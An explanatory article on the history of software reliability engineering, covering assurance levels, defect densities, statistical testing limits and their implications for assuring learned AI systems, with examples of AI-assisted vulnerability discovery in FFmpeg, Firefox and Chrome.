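# Software reliability history and what it implies for guaranteeing AI behavior

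## Faults, failures and levels of assurance

Software reliability is the branch of engineering concerned with how often programs fail in use and what evidence can support a claim about that. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) traces the field to a mathematical model of 1967 and a NATO conference in 1968, where about fifty specialists discussed systems that were late and full of bugs. One of them, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, called testing "a very inefficient way of convincing oneself of the correctness of a program". Engineers have since gathered evidence by counting the mistakes in code, by keeping statistics on running programs and, in a few cases, by mathematical proof. These methods were developed for programs that people write line by line. A learned system, such as a neural network or a chatbot, gets its behavior from training on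 data, and it isn't obvious how much of the older evidence applies to such systems.

### A program with one wrong answer

Here is a complete function in the programming language C. It takes a whole number from 0 to 65,535 and should return the next one up.

```
uint16_t next(uint16_t n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

The function gives the right answer for all but one of its 65,536 possible inputs. A `uint16_t` holds sixteen binary digits, too few to represent 65,536, so on the input 65,535 the result wraps around to 0.

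The mistake in the code is a *fault* (programmers also say bug or defect). A *failure* occurs when the running program does something wrong, as it does here when somebody enters 65,535. The fault has been there since the code was written and may go decades without causing a failure. The code does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, even call software reliability meaningless in this sense, since a program is either correct or incorrect. The randomness comes from the inputs, because nobody knows which ones the program will receive, or when.

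That is why engineers need the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in real use. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from its profile. If all 65,536 inputs are equally likely, the C function has a probability of failure on demand of about 1.5 × 10^-5. If the inputs are head counts on a ferry that holds 2,000 people, the probability is zero. If they come from a sensor that sticks at its maximum reading 1% of the time, it is 0.01. The code and the fault are identical in all three cases, so a reliability figure is almost uninformative without its operational profile.

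The match between past and future inputs must also be exact. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a program with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's operating records never contain that combination. A customer whose inputs otherwise match the records, but who occasionally happens to send that combination, will see failures that could not have been predicted from the records.

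For systems that run continuously, engineers usually quote a *failure rate per hour*. If each input causes a failure with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of inputs per hour times the number of hours. If all inputs are equally likely, the C function has a 42% chance of failing within the first hour when it is called ten times a second, but the average wait for a failure is about 179 years when it is called once a day. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that, to keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight down to 10^-9, the software may fail on no more than about 3 in every 10^15 inputs. *Ultra-high reliability* refers to their top band, fewer than 10^-7 failures per hour.

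The formula assumes that p stays constant. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think this is usually false because most programs have memory. For example, a program that fails when its sixteen-bit count of runs overflows will work 65,535 times in a row and then fail for certain, with no warning from the earlier successes. This is a fair objection to the formula, but a weaker objection to the idea of a failure probability, since one can treat everything that has reached a program since its last restart as a single long input, as Ladkin and Littlewood do for an operating system. However, such inputs almost never repeat, which makes past records a much poorer guide.

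### Assurance levels

An *assurance level* is a grade of required confidence or rigor, set by how much harm a failure could cause. A flight control computer should have to meet a higher level than a seat-back film player.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has two numerical bands, one for functions that act only rarely, such as opening a relief valve when a reactor overheats, and one for functions in frequent or constant use.

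| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, including the sensor, the computer and the valve, and the software inherits the level of the function it serves. Ladkin and Littlewood call it an apparent oddity that the function has a reliability figure, but the standard does not require anyone to show that the software achieves its share of it. The standard recommends development methods instead. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of university course notes, presents the bands as measures for random hardware failures, which fits that practice. Ladkin and Littlewood believe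 the demonstration for software should be routine, but know of very few cases in which anyone has done it adequately. So "SIL 3 software" normally means software built by the methods recommended for SIL 3, not software with a measured failure rate below 10^-7 per hour.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grades the conditions that failures can cause in an airplane by severity and sets a tolerable frequency for each grade. DO-178C, the guidance document for airborne software that the industry body RTCA issued in 2011, has five corresponding software levels. A program's level depends on the worst condition it could cause. The frequencies in the table below apply to the airplane's condition, not to the software. The last column gives the number of objectives a developer must meet at each level, according to *What is DO-178C*, a guide from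 the software vendor Ansys.

| Software level | Worst condition the software could cause | Tolerable frequency of that condition, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 10^-9 or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10^-7 or less | 69 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10^-5 or less | 62 |
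| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 10^-3 or less | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 |

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reconstructs the rough calculation behind the figure of 10^-9. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, logs about 10^7 hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions per aircraft. For none of them to be expected during the life of the fleet, each can occur at a rate of at most about 10^-9 per hour.

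DO-178C prescribes activities, and it states that development to a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor). The developer must write plans, carry out reviews and tests, and keep records that link each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that exercise it. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but people independent of the developers must satisfy 30 objectives at Level A and 18 at Level B.

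Rushby points out a conundrum. The tolerable frequencies are rates, but the activities are all about correctness and the higher levels just contain more of them, so it is unclear why a little more evidence of correctness should imply a failure rate a hundred times lower. He favors an answer that other reliability researchers had proposed, which is that extra evidence raises the probability that the software is *perfect*, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. That probability can then be used to estimate the failure rate, but experts have to judge it and can't derive it from a list of completed objectives.

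### Verification, validation, testing and proof

Engineers *verify* a system by checking that it meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what it must and must not do, and *validate* it by checking that the specification is the right one. The C function shows why they distinguish the two. It has a fault if the specification is "return the next whole number", but the same code is correct if the specification is "count upward, and start again from 0 after 65,535".

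Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor, and its instructions were to leave all controlled variables as they were if something went wrong. Something did go wrong, just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. By "controlled variables" the system engineers had meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers took it to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting. So the program held the valve open, and the reactor overheated. Verifying the program against the programmers' reading would have found nothing wrong.

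There are two broad ways to verify a program. *Testing* runs it on some inputs and checks the outputs using a *test oracle*, which is whatever decides if an output is right or wrong. A laptop can try every input to the C function in well under a second, and testing is then as good as proof. But a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, which would take some 10^22 years to test at a billion per second. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, where engineers cannot determine all the possible states. Testers therefore sample, and even a large sample can miss the one case that matters. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed the next day. No practical amount of sampling can support a claim of 10^-9 failures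 per hour.

*Proof* covers every input at once by treating the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and showing that the output meets the specification whatever value the unknown takes. An attempt to prove the C function correct fails at exactly one step, because n + 1 fits into sixteen binary digits only if n is less than 65,535. In *formal verification*, a computer checks every step of such a proof. Researchers have formally verified whole programs, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert.

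A proof's coverage is complete only for what the specification mentions, and only while the proof's assumptions hold. The *trusted computing base* is everything the guarantee depends on that the prover has assumed to be correct instead of proving. Such assumptions are easy to overlook. Ladkin and Littlewood report on an application whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

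### Where learned systems differ

A neural network is also a program, but the code that people write for it is short and mostly repeats multiplication and addition. The network's behavior comes from the numbers it uses, called *weights*, of which a large language model has billions. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to give better outputs on example data. No line of code contains the rule by which a network classifies a shape as a pedestrian, so a reviewer cannot read the design line by line, and an engineer cannot trace a requirement to the code that meets it.

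Some of this vocabulary applies to learned systems better than the rest. *Failure* still applies, provided someone can say what the right output would have been, and a learned system has an operational profile like any other system. *Fault* is harder to apply, because it's hard to say which of several billion weights is the mistake. A language model that picks its words partly at random also adds a new source of chance, since it may fail on a prompt today and handle it properly tomorrow, whereas an ordinary program that fails will fail again if exactly the same circumstances recur. The probability of failure on demand can include this randomness because it is already a probability.

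Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that confidence in conventional critical software rests mostly on a strong understanding of how it works. Engineers currently lack this understanding of learned components, so they treat the system as a black box and either test it at random or "red-team" it, which means having people try to provoke bad behavior. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these methods provide very low confidence.

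Often there is no complete specification either. Nobody can write down exactly which grids of pixels show a pedestrian, which is a large part of why people resort to training. General-purpose models are even harder to specify, because their developers don't know what applications others will build on them. Specifications for ordinary software are also incomplete and keep changing, as Shaw would point out, and much of what clients want is never written down. But Level A software has detailed requirements that people can check it against, and no one has written the equivalent for everything people ask of a language model. Shaw sees a deeper difference, which is that generative AI is based on statistics and older software on logic. In her view, this limits any assurance about generative AI's results to statements of probability.

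Standards writers have begun to respond. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the date for the third edition of IEC 61508. A draft part on the website of the British standards body BSI covers some kinds of artificial intelligence and sorts them into "software technology classes". The standard applies to class I as it is, and to class II only with additional requirements from a separate document. But a standard can cover learned systems without settling what level of assurance is realistic for them, or which of the techniques that engineers developed for written software still work on them.

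## Counts of defects in large codebases

The simplest evidence of a program's quality is the number of faults people have found in it. Dividing that number by the program's size gives the *defect density*, usually quoted in faults per thousand lines of code.

A common rule of thumb is that software contains 1 to 3 faults per thousand lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, takes this figure from a 2004 study of software reuse by Mohagheghi and colleagues and uses it to estimate the number of faults in an ordinary operating system. At that rate, Linux, with about 40 million lines, would have 40,000 to 120,000 faults. Nobody has counted them, and the estimate is extrapolated from other code. Heiser allows that quality may have improved in the past twenty years.

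Careful developers leave fewer defects in their code. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin 2005) collects the figures below, except Heiser's. The company Praxis built both SHOLIS, which helps helicopters land on ships, and the security software for the Mondex smart card.

| Software | Faults per thousand lines | Which lines count |
|---|---|---|
| Heiser's rule of thumb | 1 to 3 | source lines |
| Good practice, as four specialists agreed in 2004 | less than 1 | delivered lines |
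| C code written under Les Hatton's "Safer C" rules | 0.24 | executable lines only |
| SHOLIS, 1997 | 0.22 | all source lines, including comments |
| Mondex, 1999 | 0.04 | all source lines, including comments |

These rows are not strictly comparable. If half the lines in a Praxis program were comments, its density per executable line would be twice as high. The good-practice figure comes from a discussion among experts, not a measurement. The Praxis densities are based on very few faults, about six in the 27,000 lines of SHOLIS and four in the 100,000 lines of Mondex.

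A bigger problem is that people can count only the faults they find. The number depends on how many people use a program, for how long, and how hard anyone looks, so a program that nobody runs has a recorded density of zero. Companies also publish densities from static analyzers such as Coverity, which search source code for suspicious patterns without running it. An analyzer searches every program the same way, which makes comparisons fairer. Some of what it flags is harmless, though, and it misses any fault that doesn't match one of its patterns. It would probably have found nothing wrong with the reactor program that held the catalyst valve open.

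### Why a count is not a failure rate

Most faults rarely have any effect. Linux may contain tens of thousands of them, but Heiser cites a vulnerability list that shows only about ten critical exploits a year.

In a study published in 1984, Edward Adams of IBM analyzed the design faults that customers had reported in the company's software from 1975 to 1980. According to Ladkin, a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. Customers encountered such rare faults only because the software ran on so many machines. Across 5,000 machines, a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years of operation causes about one failure a year. Adams also found that a small number of faults with high failure rates caused most of the trouble, and that these tended to be discovered early in the software's life.

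A program with more faults can easily be more reliable than one with fewer. A program with 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years will fail about once in 50 years, while a program with a single fault that causes a failure every month will fail 600 times as often. Removing 90 of the first program's faults would cut its defect density by 90%, but most users would never notice.

Adams concluded that once a program has had some hundreds of months of use, a typical IBM customer should wait for a fault to cause trouble before installing the fix, instead of installing every available fix in advance. The remaining faults are mostly rare, and the fixes can introduce new ones.

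In an experiment reported in *Software reliability*, researchers ran a program repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate the failure rate of each fault, and the rates varied widely. As they corrected faults, the logarithm of the program's failure rate fell in a nearly straight line, so each correction removed roughly the same proportion of the remaining failures. The experiment contradicts the assumption, made by many popular reliability models, that all faults are about equally likely to cause a failure.

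Ladkin infers from Adams's data that testing can find the causes of at most two-thirds of failures. That seems too pessimistic, because if a third of the reported *faults* cause failures extremely rarely, they should account for far less than a third of the *failures* users experience.

### A worst case from a count

Adams had years of failure reports. Before release, developers may have only an estimate of how many faults remain and not know how often each will cause a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, show that such an estimate is enough to derive a worst-case bound on reliability. They first published the bound in 1996.

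Suppose that a fault causes failures at a rate of r per hour, and that the developers fix it as soon as it causes one. The chance that the fault is still there after T hours of use is e^(−rT). The failure rate we should expect it to contribute from then on is therefore

r × e^(−rT).

This is small if r is large, because the fault has almost certainly shown itself and gone. It is also small if r is small, because the fault hardly ever does anything. To find the worst case in between, differentiate with respect to r, which gives (1 − rT) × e^(−rT), and set the result to zero. The solution is r = 1/T, and substituting it back gives a contribution of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault has a higher expected contribution than this, whatever its rate. N faults together contribute at most

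N/(eT).

For example, a 100,000-line program with one fault per thousand lines has N = 100. After a million hours of use, its expected failure rate is at most 100/(2.718 × 10^6), or about 3.7 × 10^-5 per hour, which is one failure in about three years of continuous running. At Mondex's fault density, the same program would have only four faults, and the bound would be 1.5 × 10^-6 per hour.

The bound applies to an average, so a single program can exceed it by chance. If each of the 100 faults had the worst possible rate of one failure per million hours, 37 of them would probably remain, give or take ten.

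The failure rate falls slowly. To reach 10^-9 failures per hour, a program with 100 initial faults would need up to 3.7 × 10^10 hours, or 4.2 million years, of operation and correction. The aircraft fleet in Rushby's calculation operates for only 10^7 hours over its lifetime.

The outlook is much better for a program that may have no faults at all. If a small program has a 90% chance of being fault-free and otherwise contains one fault, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. Bishop and Bloomfield see very significant gains from this approach if someone can justify the 90% figure. The chance of being fault-free is close to Rushby's idea of a probability of perfection.

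The derivation assumes that fixing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others, that the operational profile stays the same, that no two faults cause failures on the same inputs, and that developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. If a fault instead causes d failures before anyone fixes it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). The estimate of N matters more than this last assumption. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) points out that the bound is invalid if people later find more than N faults. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* obtains a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested.

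The total number of faults, N, has no clear meaning for a learned system, because nobody can point to the faulty weights. One could count each kind of mistake, such as taking mailboxes for pedestrians, as a fault, but there is no record of faults per million weights from which to estimate the total.

Retraining produces a new program, so T starts again from zero, but a popular chatbot accumulates hours quickly. If it holds 100,000 conversations at a time, it logs a million hours in ten hours. The bigger problem is that the bound depends on repairs, and hours of use help only because they lead to repairs. While the model stays the same, nobody is removing defects, so its failure rate stays the same however large T gets. When the developers retrain the model to remove a mistake, they change weights that other behavior depends on, so other mistakes may become more or less common and new ones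 may appear. Ordinary fixes also have side effects, as Adams found, but a programmer can usually change one line and leave the rest of the program as it was.

The other assumptions are just as doubtful for a chatbot. Its operational profile shifts as people find new uses for it, and many of its failures are plausible false answers that no one notices or reports.

### What AI found in heavily tested code

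Even for ordinary software, the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of N. Events in 2026 suggest that such estimates may be too low for some of the world's most heavily tested programs.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to search for *vulnerabilities*, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. They gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine, with a short request to find a vulnerability, and told each copy to concentrate on a different file. The model read the code, guessed where a fault might be, and ran the program to check.

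One of the faults it found closely resembles the one in the C function that fails on 65,535. It was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Each entry in the table has sixteen binary digits, and 65,535 stands for "no slice". This works for real videos, which use a handful of slices per frame. But an attacker can construct a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, so that the last slice is also number 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes a nonexistent neighboring block for a real one and writes data outside the memory it should be using. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and it became a vulnerability when somebody reorganized the code in 2010.

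Testers had fuzzed FFmpeg for years. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The line goes wrong on only a few inputs, and a random file is very unlikely to have 65,536 slices in one frame.

The oldest fault that Carlini and colleagues describe had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending network packets with carefully chosen sequence numbers. The cause was again arithmetic that wraps around, which meant a number could appear to be both below one limit and above a higher one.

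Browser developers have reported much larger numbers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 20 to 30 security fixes a month in Firefox throughout 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the faults fixed that month, and Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. One such fault is usually not enough to break into a computer, because Firefox has several layers of defense. The sample of reports Mozilla published includes faults that were 15 and 20 years old. It also includes another 16-bit overflow, triggered by an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows, that fuzzers had missed for years.

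Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the company fixed 1,072 security faults in two consecutive releases of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. AI helped find and fix them. One fault that Google found with its Gemini model had been in the browser for more than 13 years and would have let a compromised web page process trick the browser into reading local files.

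In 2025 Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, found a fault in the database engine SQLite that, according to Techzine, had escaped years of fuzzing and manual inspection. Google Cloud says attackers already knew of the fault and were about to use it. Big Sleep and a tool called CodeMender now examine changes to Chrome every 24 hours, and in May 2026 this screening stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* that an AI system from the company AISLE discovered all twelve vulnerabilities announced in the encryption library OpenSSL on January 27, 2026.

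Security fixes in Firefox rose sharply in April 2026 because the search for defects improved, not because the code got worse. Tsai (2026), in *Hardening Firefox With Mythos*, quotes Mozilla's figures for two Claude models. The earlier model, Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Disclosures also rose across the industry. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Older defect densities are therefore best read as lower limits.

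Raw defect counts from AI can also be too high. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) lists 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. In an earlier sample of 198 reports, though, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

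By November the list had grown to 37,966 entries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 of them as fixed, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, and notes that the developers of the data-transfer tool curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already found the small number of fixes odd in June, and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. To explain the small number, Anthropic had said in May that many projects were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, that it was probably missing some fixes, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days can't explain much of the November figure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), however, argues that VulnCheck's criticism partly misreads the data, and points out that the list omits whatever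 partner companies fix in their own products. The Firefox and Chrome numbers are firmer evidence than the Glasswing total, because they count faults that the developers themselves accepted and fixed.

The faults in Firefox and FFmpeg stayed hidden for so long because ordinary inputs almost never trigger them, as with the 5,000-year faults at IBM, so their discovery doesn't show that either program was unreliable in ordinary use. But an attacker can choose inputs that trigger such a fault every time. Adams's advice to leave rare faults alone is therefore bad advice for software that strangers can reach over the internet, and equally for a chatbot when some of its users are looking for prompts that make it misbehave.

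### Removing a whole class of faults

Finding faults one at a time can take a very long time, and Mozilla does not think it has found them all in Firefox. Developers can sometimes make a whole class of faults impossible instead. In recent years, security researchers had sent Mozilla several reports of attacks that tampered with *prototypes*, the templates from which objects in JavaScript inherit their properties. Mozilla's engineers changed Firefox to freeze prototypes by default rather than fix each fault separately. When they later read the logs of their AI bug hunt, they saw that the models had tried this kind of attack many times and failed.

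The best-documented example is *memory safety*. Programs in C and C++ can read or write outside the memory allocated to a piece of data, as FFmpeg did. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects most code that could do this and adds checks that stop the program in the remaining cases.

Google has increasingly written Android's new code in Rust. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. It estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, and its Rust code 0.2 per million. The C and C++ figure equals one per thousand lines, which Ladkin and his colleagues regarded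 as the limit of good practice for faults of every kind, not just memory-safety vulnerabilities.

The figure of 0.2 per million lines comes from a single vulnerability, caught by Google before release, in about five million lines of Rust. One case is very weak evidence, and it is also compatible with a true density of up to about 1.1 per million lines. People have also had less time to search the Rust code, but new code usually has more vulnerabilities. ThreatDown reports that Google found the vast majority of vulnerabilities in new or recently modified code. Better searching raised Firefox's monthly count by a factor of fifteen to twenty, so a lack of searching is unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

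Rust programmers sometimes need to handle memory directly, in code they mark as *unsafe*, where memory faults can still occur. About 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe, including the code behind the near-miss. Carlini and colleagues found a similar fault in the unsafe part of a virtual machine monitor that was otherwise memory-safe. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors, such as charging a customer twice. Proofs can rule out memory faults as well. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes 105 million fuzzing runs that found no memory faults in the proved code of a compression library but exposed two bugs outside it.

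Existing code is harder to protect, because rewriting millions of lines takes years. In the meantime, Google is making Chrome's C++ code safer piece by piece, for instance by replacing bare memory addresses with a type that also stores the data's length. Google expects runtime checks to yield diminishing returns within a few years and regards memory-safe languages as the long-term solution.

Rust's method can remove a class of memory faults because invalid memory access has an exact definition, the compiler can check every line against it, and the protection holds however badly the programmer wrote the rest. By contrast, training a chatbot not to reveal medical records makes such answers rarer on prompts that resemble the training examples, which is closer to fixing many faults at once than to removing the class. Nobody can inspect the weights afterwards and confirm that no prompt will bring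 the records out.

The nearest equivalents restrict what a model can do, whatever it has learned. A model that never receives medical records, in training or in use, cannot reveal them. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot make a payment. If the surrounding software only lets a model choose from ten prepared replies, the customer will see only those replies.

Sometimes designers can build the restriction into the network itself. If all the weights are zero or positive, and each unit's output never falls when its input rises, then raising any input to the network can never lower its output. A credit-scoring network built this way cannot lower an applicant's score for having a higher income, regardless of the data it was trained on.

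Such restrictions resemble memory safety because they hold even if the training went badly. But they need an exact rule. There is one for payments and incomes, but nobody has an equally exact rule for bad medical advice, and a model that can write any text can write bad medical advice. A developer could prevent this by allowing only approved sentences, but the model would then be unable to do most of what people use it for.

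## What failure-free testing can show

The most direct way to measure how often a program fails is to run it on random inputs from its operational profile and count the failures. Critical software generally has to pass with no failures, because a regulator is unlikely to license a program with a known fault. A program that passes can still have a nonzero probability of failure, and how small a probability the test can support depends on the length of the test.

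### The 3/p rule

Suppose a program fails on each input with probability p, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. The program then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

An engineer wants to claim that a program's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. If the claim is false, the program has at most a 0.999^n chance of passing all n tests. For n = 100 that chance is 90%, so passing 100 tests is very weak evidence. For n = 2,995 it is just under 5%, so statisticians say that passing all 2,995 tests gives the engineer 95% confidence in the claim.

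To get the rule for any target p, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figures for systems that run continuously, with failure-free hours in place of failure-free tests.

| Target | Failure-free tests (or hours) for 95% confidence | Duration at one test per second | Duration in hours of operation on one machine |
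|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 4 months |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 3.4 years |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 3.5 days | 34 years |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 5 weeks | 340 years |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 11 months | 3,400 years |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 9.5 years | 34,000 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 95 years | 340,000 years |

The derivation does not depend on how the program was made, so the rule applies to a neural network just as it does to handwritten code.

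A confidence of 95% means that a program that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a program that passed meets the target also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test. If 1,000 programs are tested, and one is excellent while the other 999 just miss the target, about 50 of the 999 will pass. Only about one in 51 of the passing programs would then meet the target, even though the test gives 95% confidence.

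*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real use of the rule. A utility company offered to show its regulator that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor had a probability of failure on demand below 10^-3. The target was modest because the plant had other defenses, including a simple backup system without software. The company could simulate realistic emergencies, and both sides accepted that they could tell whether the software had responded correctly. For 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure, and they settled on 5,000.

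The difficult case is a series of tests that ends in a failure. If testing continued unchanged, 6,636 tests with one failure among them would support the same claim. But the regulator wanted the fault fixed, and one proposal was to repeat the original series from the beginning on the repaired program. This gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also disregards the failure. A program with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing the series on each attempt. Even if none of the repairs improve it, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts.

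Littlewood and Wright propose counting every test since the start and assuming that the repair made no difference. The repaired program must pass another 5,635 tests if the failure comes on test 1,000, but only another 2,033 if it comes on the last test. Their method does not account for the possibility that a repair makes the program worse. This omission is serious for a neural network, because the old version's successes are weak evidence about a retrained one.

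### Why nobody can test for 10^-9

Software that just meets Butler and Finelli's requirement, a 10^-9 chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets for testing such expensive systems rarely allow for more than ten copies.

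Even 114 years of testing would be too short, because one failure is poor evidence of a failure rate. If the engineer sets the pass mark so that a good program has only a 5% chance of rejection, a program ten times worse will still pass about half the time. Cutting that to about 1% requires testing until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also reject voting among several versions of a program as a solution, because no feasible test can show that the versions fail independently.

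Developers normally fix faults as they find them, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the program's failure rate after each fix, then extends the curve to predict the rate after the latest one. Butler and Finelli try this on data from an experiment with six programs. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.077% with six removed. The fitted curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and each fix divides the failure probability by about four.

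The line for A1 reaches the required level, about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs, after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only once in about 10^14 inputs, so at ten inputs a second the developers would have to run the program for about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that a line through six points still holds as the failure probability falls by another eleven orders of magnitude.

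A better curve would not help much, because to bring a failure rate down to a target, developers have to find faults that cause failures at rates not far above the target. Waiting for one of those faults to cause a failure takes nearly as long as measuring the target rate directly.

### The exception for slow systems

The flight software is hard to measure partly because it gets so many inputs. In ten hours it processes 360,000 of them, and it may not fail on any. A system that receives one input an hour has only ten chances to fail in the same period, so each input can carry a much higher risk. If a test takes a tenth of a second in both cases, the slow system needs far less testing. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected time to the first failure as

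time per test × inputs per flight / allowed chance of failure.

With the same requirement of 10^-9 over ten hours, this gives the following times on one machine.

| Inputs the system receives | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

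To demonstrate a given mean time to failure with 95% confidence, engineers must run a system for about three times that long without a failure, but they can divide the testing among many machines. They can therefore, in principle, measure even ultra-high reliability if the system seldom has to act and they can test it much faster than it operates. Butler and Finelli expect this to help little, because slow systems tend to do more computing per input and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

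Computers have become much cheaper since they wrote. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a test environment at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory for a control algorithm already in service. It ran and checked 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer completes three billion tests in three and a half days. Ashmore notes that the same computer could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million combinations, in less than a day.

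Besides speed and easily made copies, such a test needs inputs that follow the operational profile and an oracle that judges every answer correctly. If the oracle cannot recognize a kind of failure, three billion clean results are no evidence against it. In Ashmore's setup, the oracle was a second, executable version of the specification, and it took up nearly all the time. Without it, each core could run about a million cases per second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that as long tests become feasible, the doubt shifts from the number of tests to the trustworthiness of the oracle and the test equipment.

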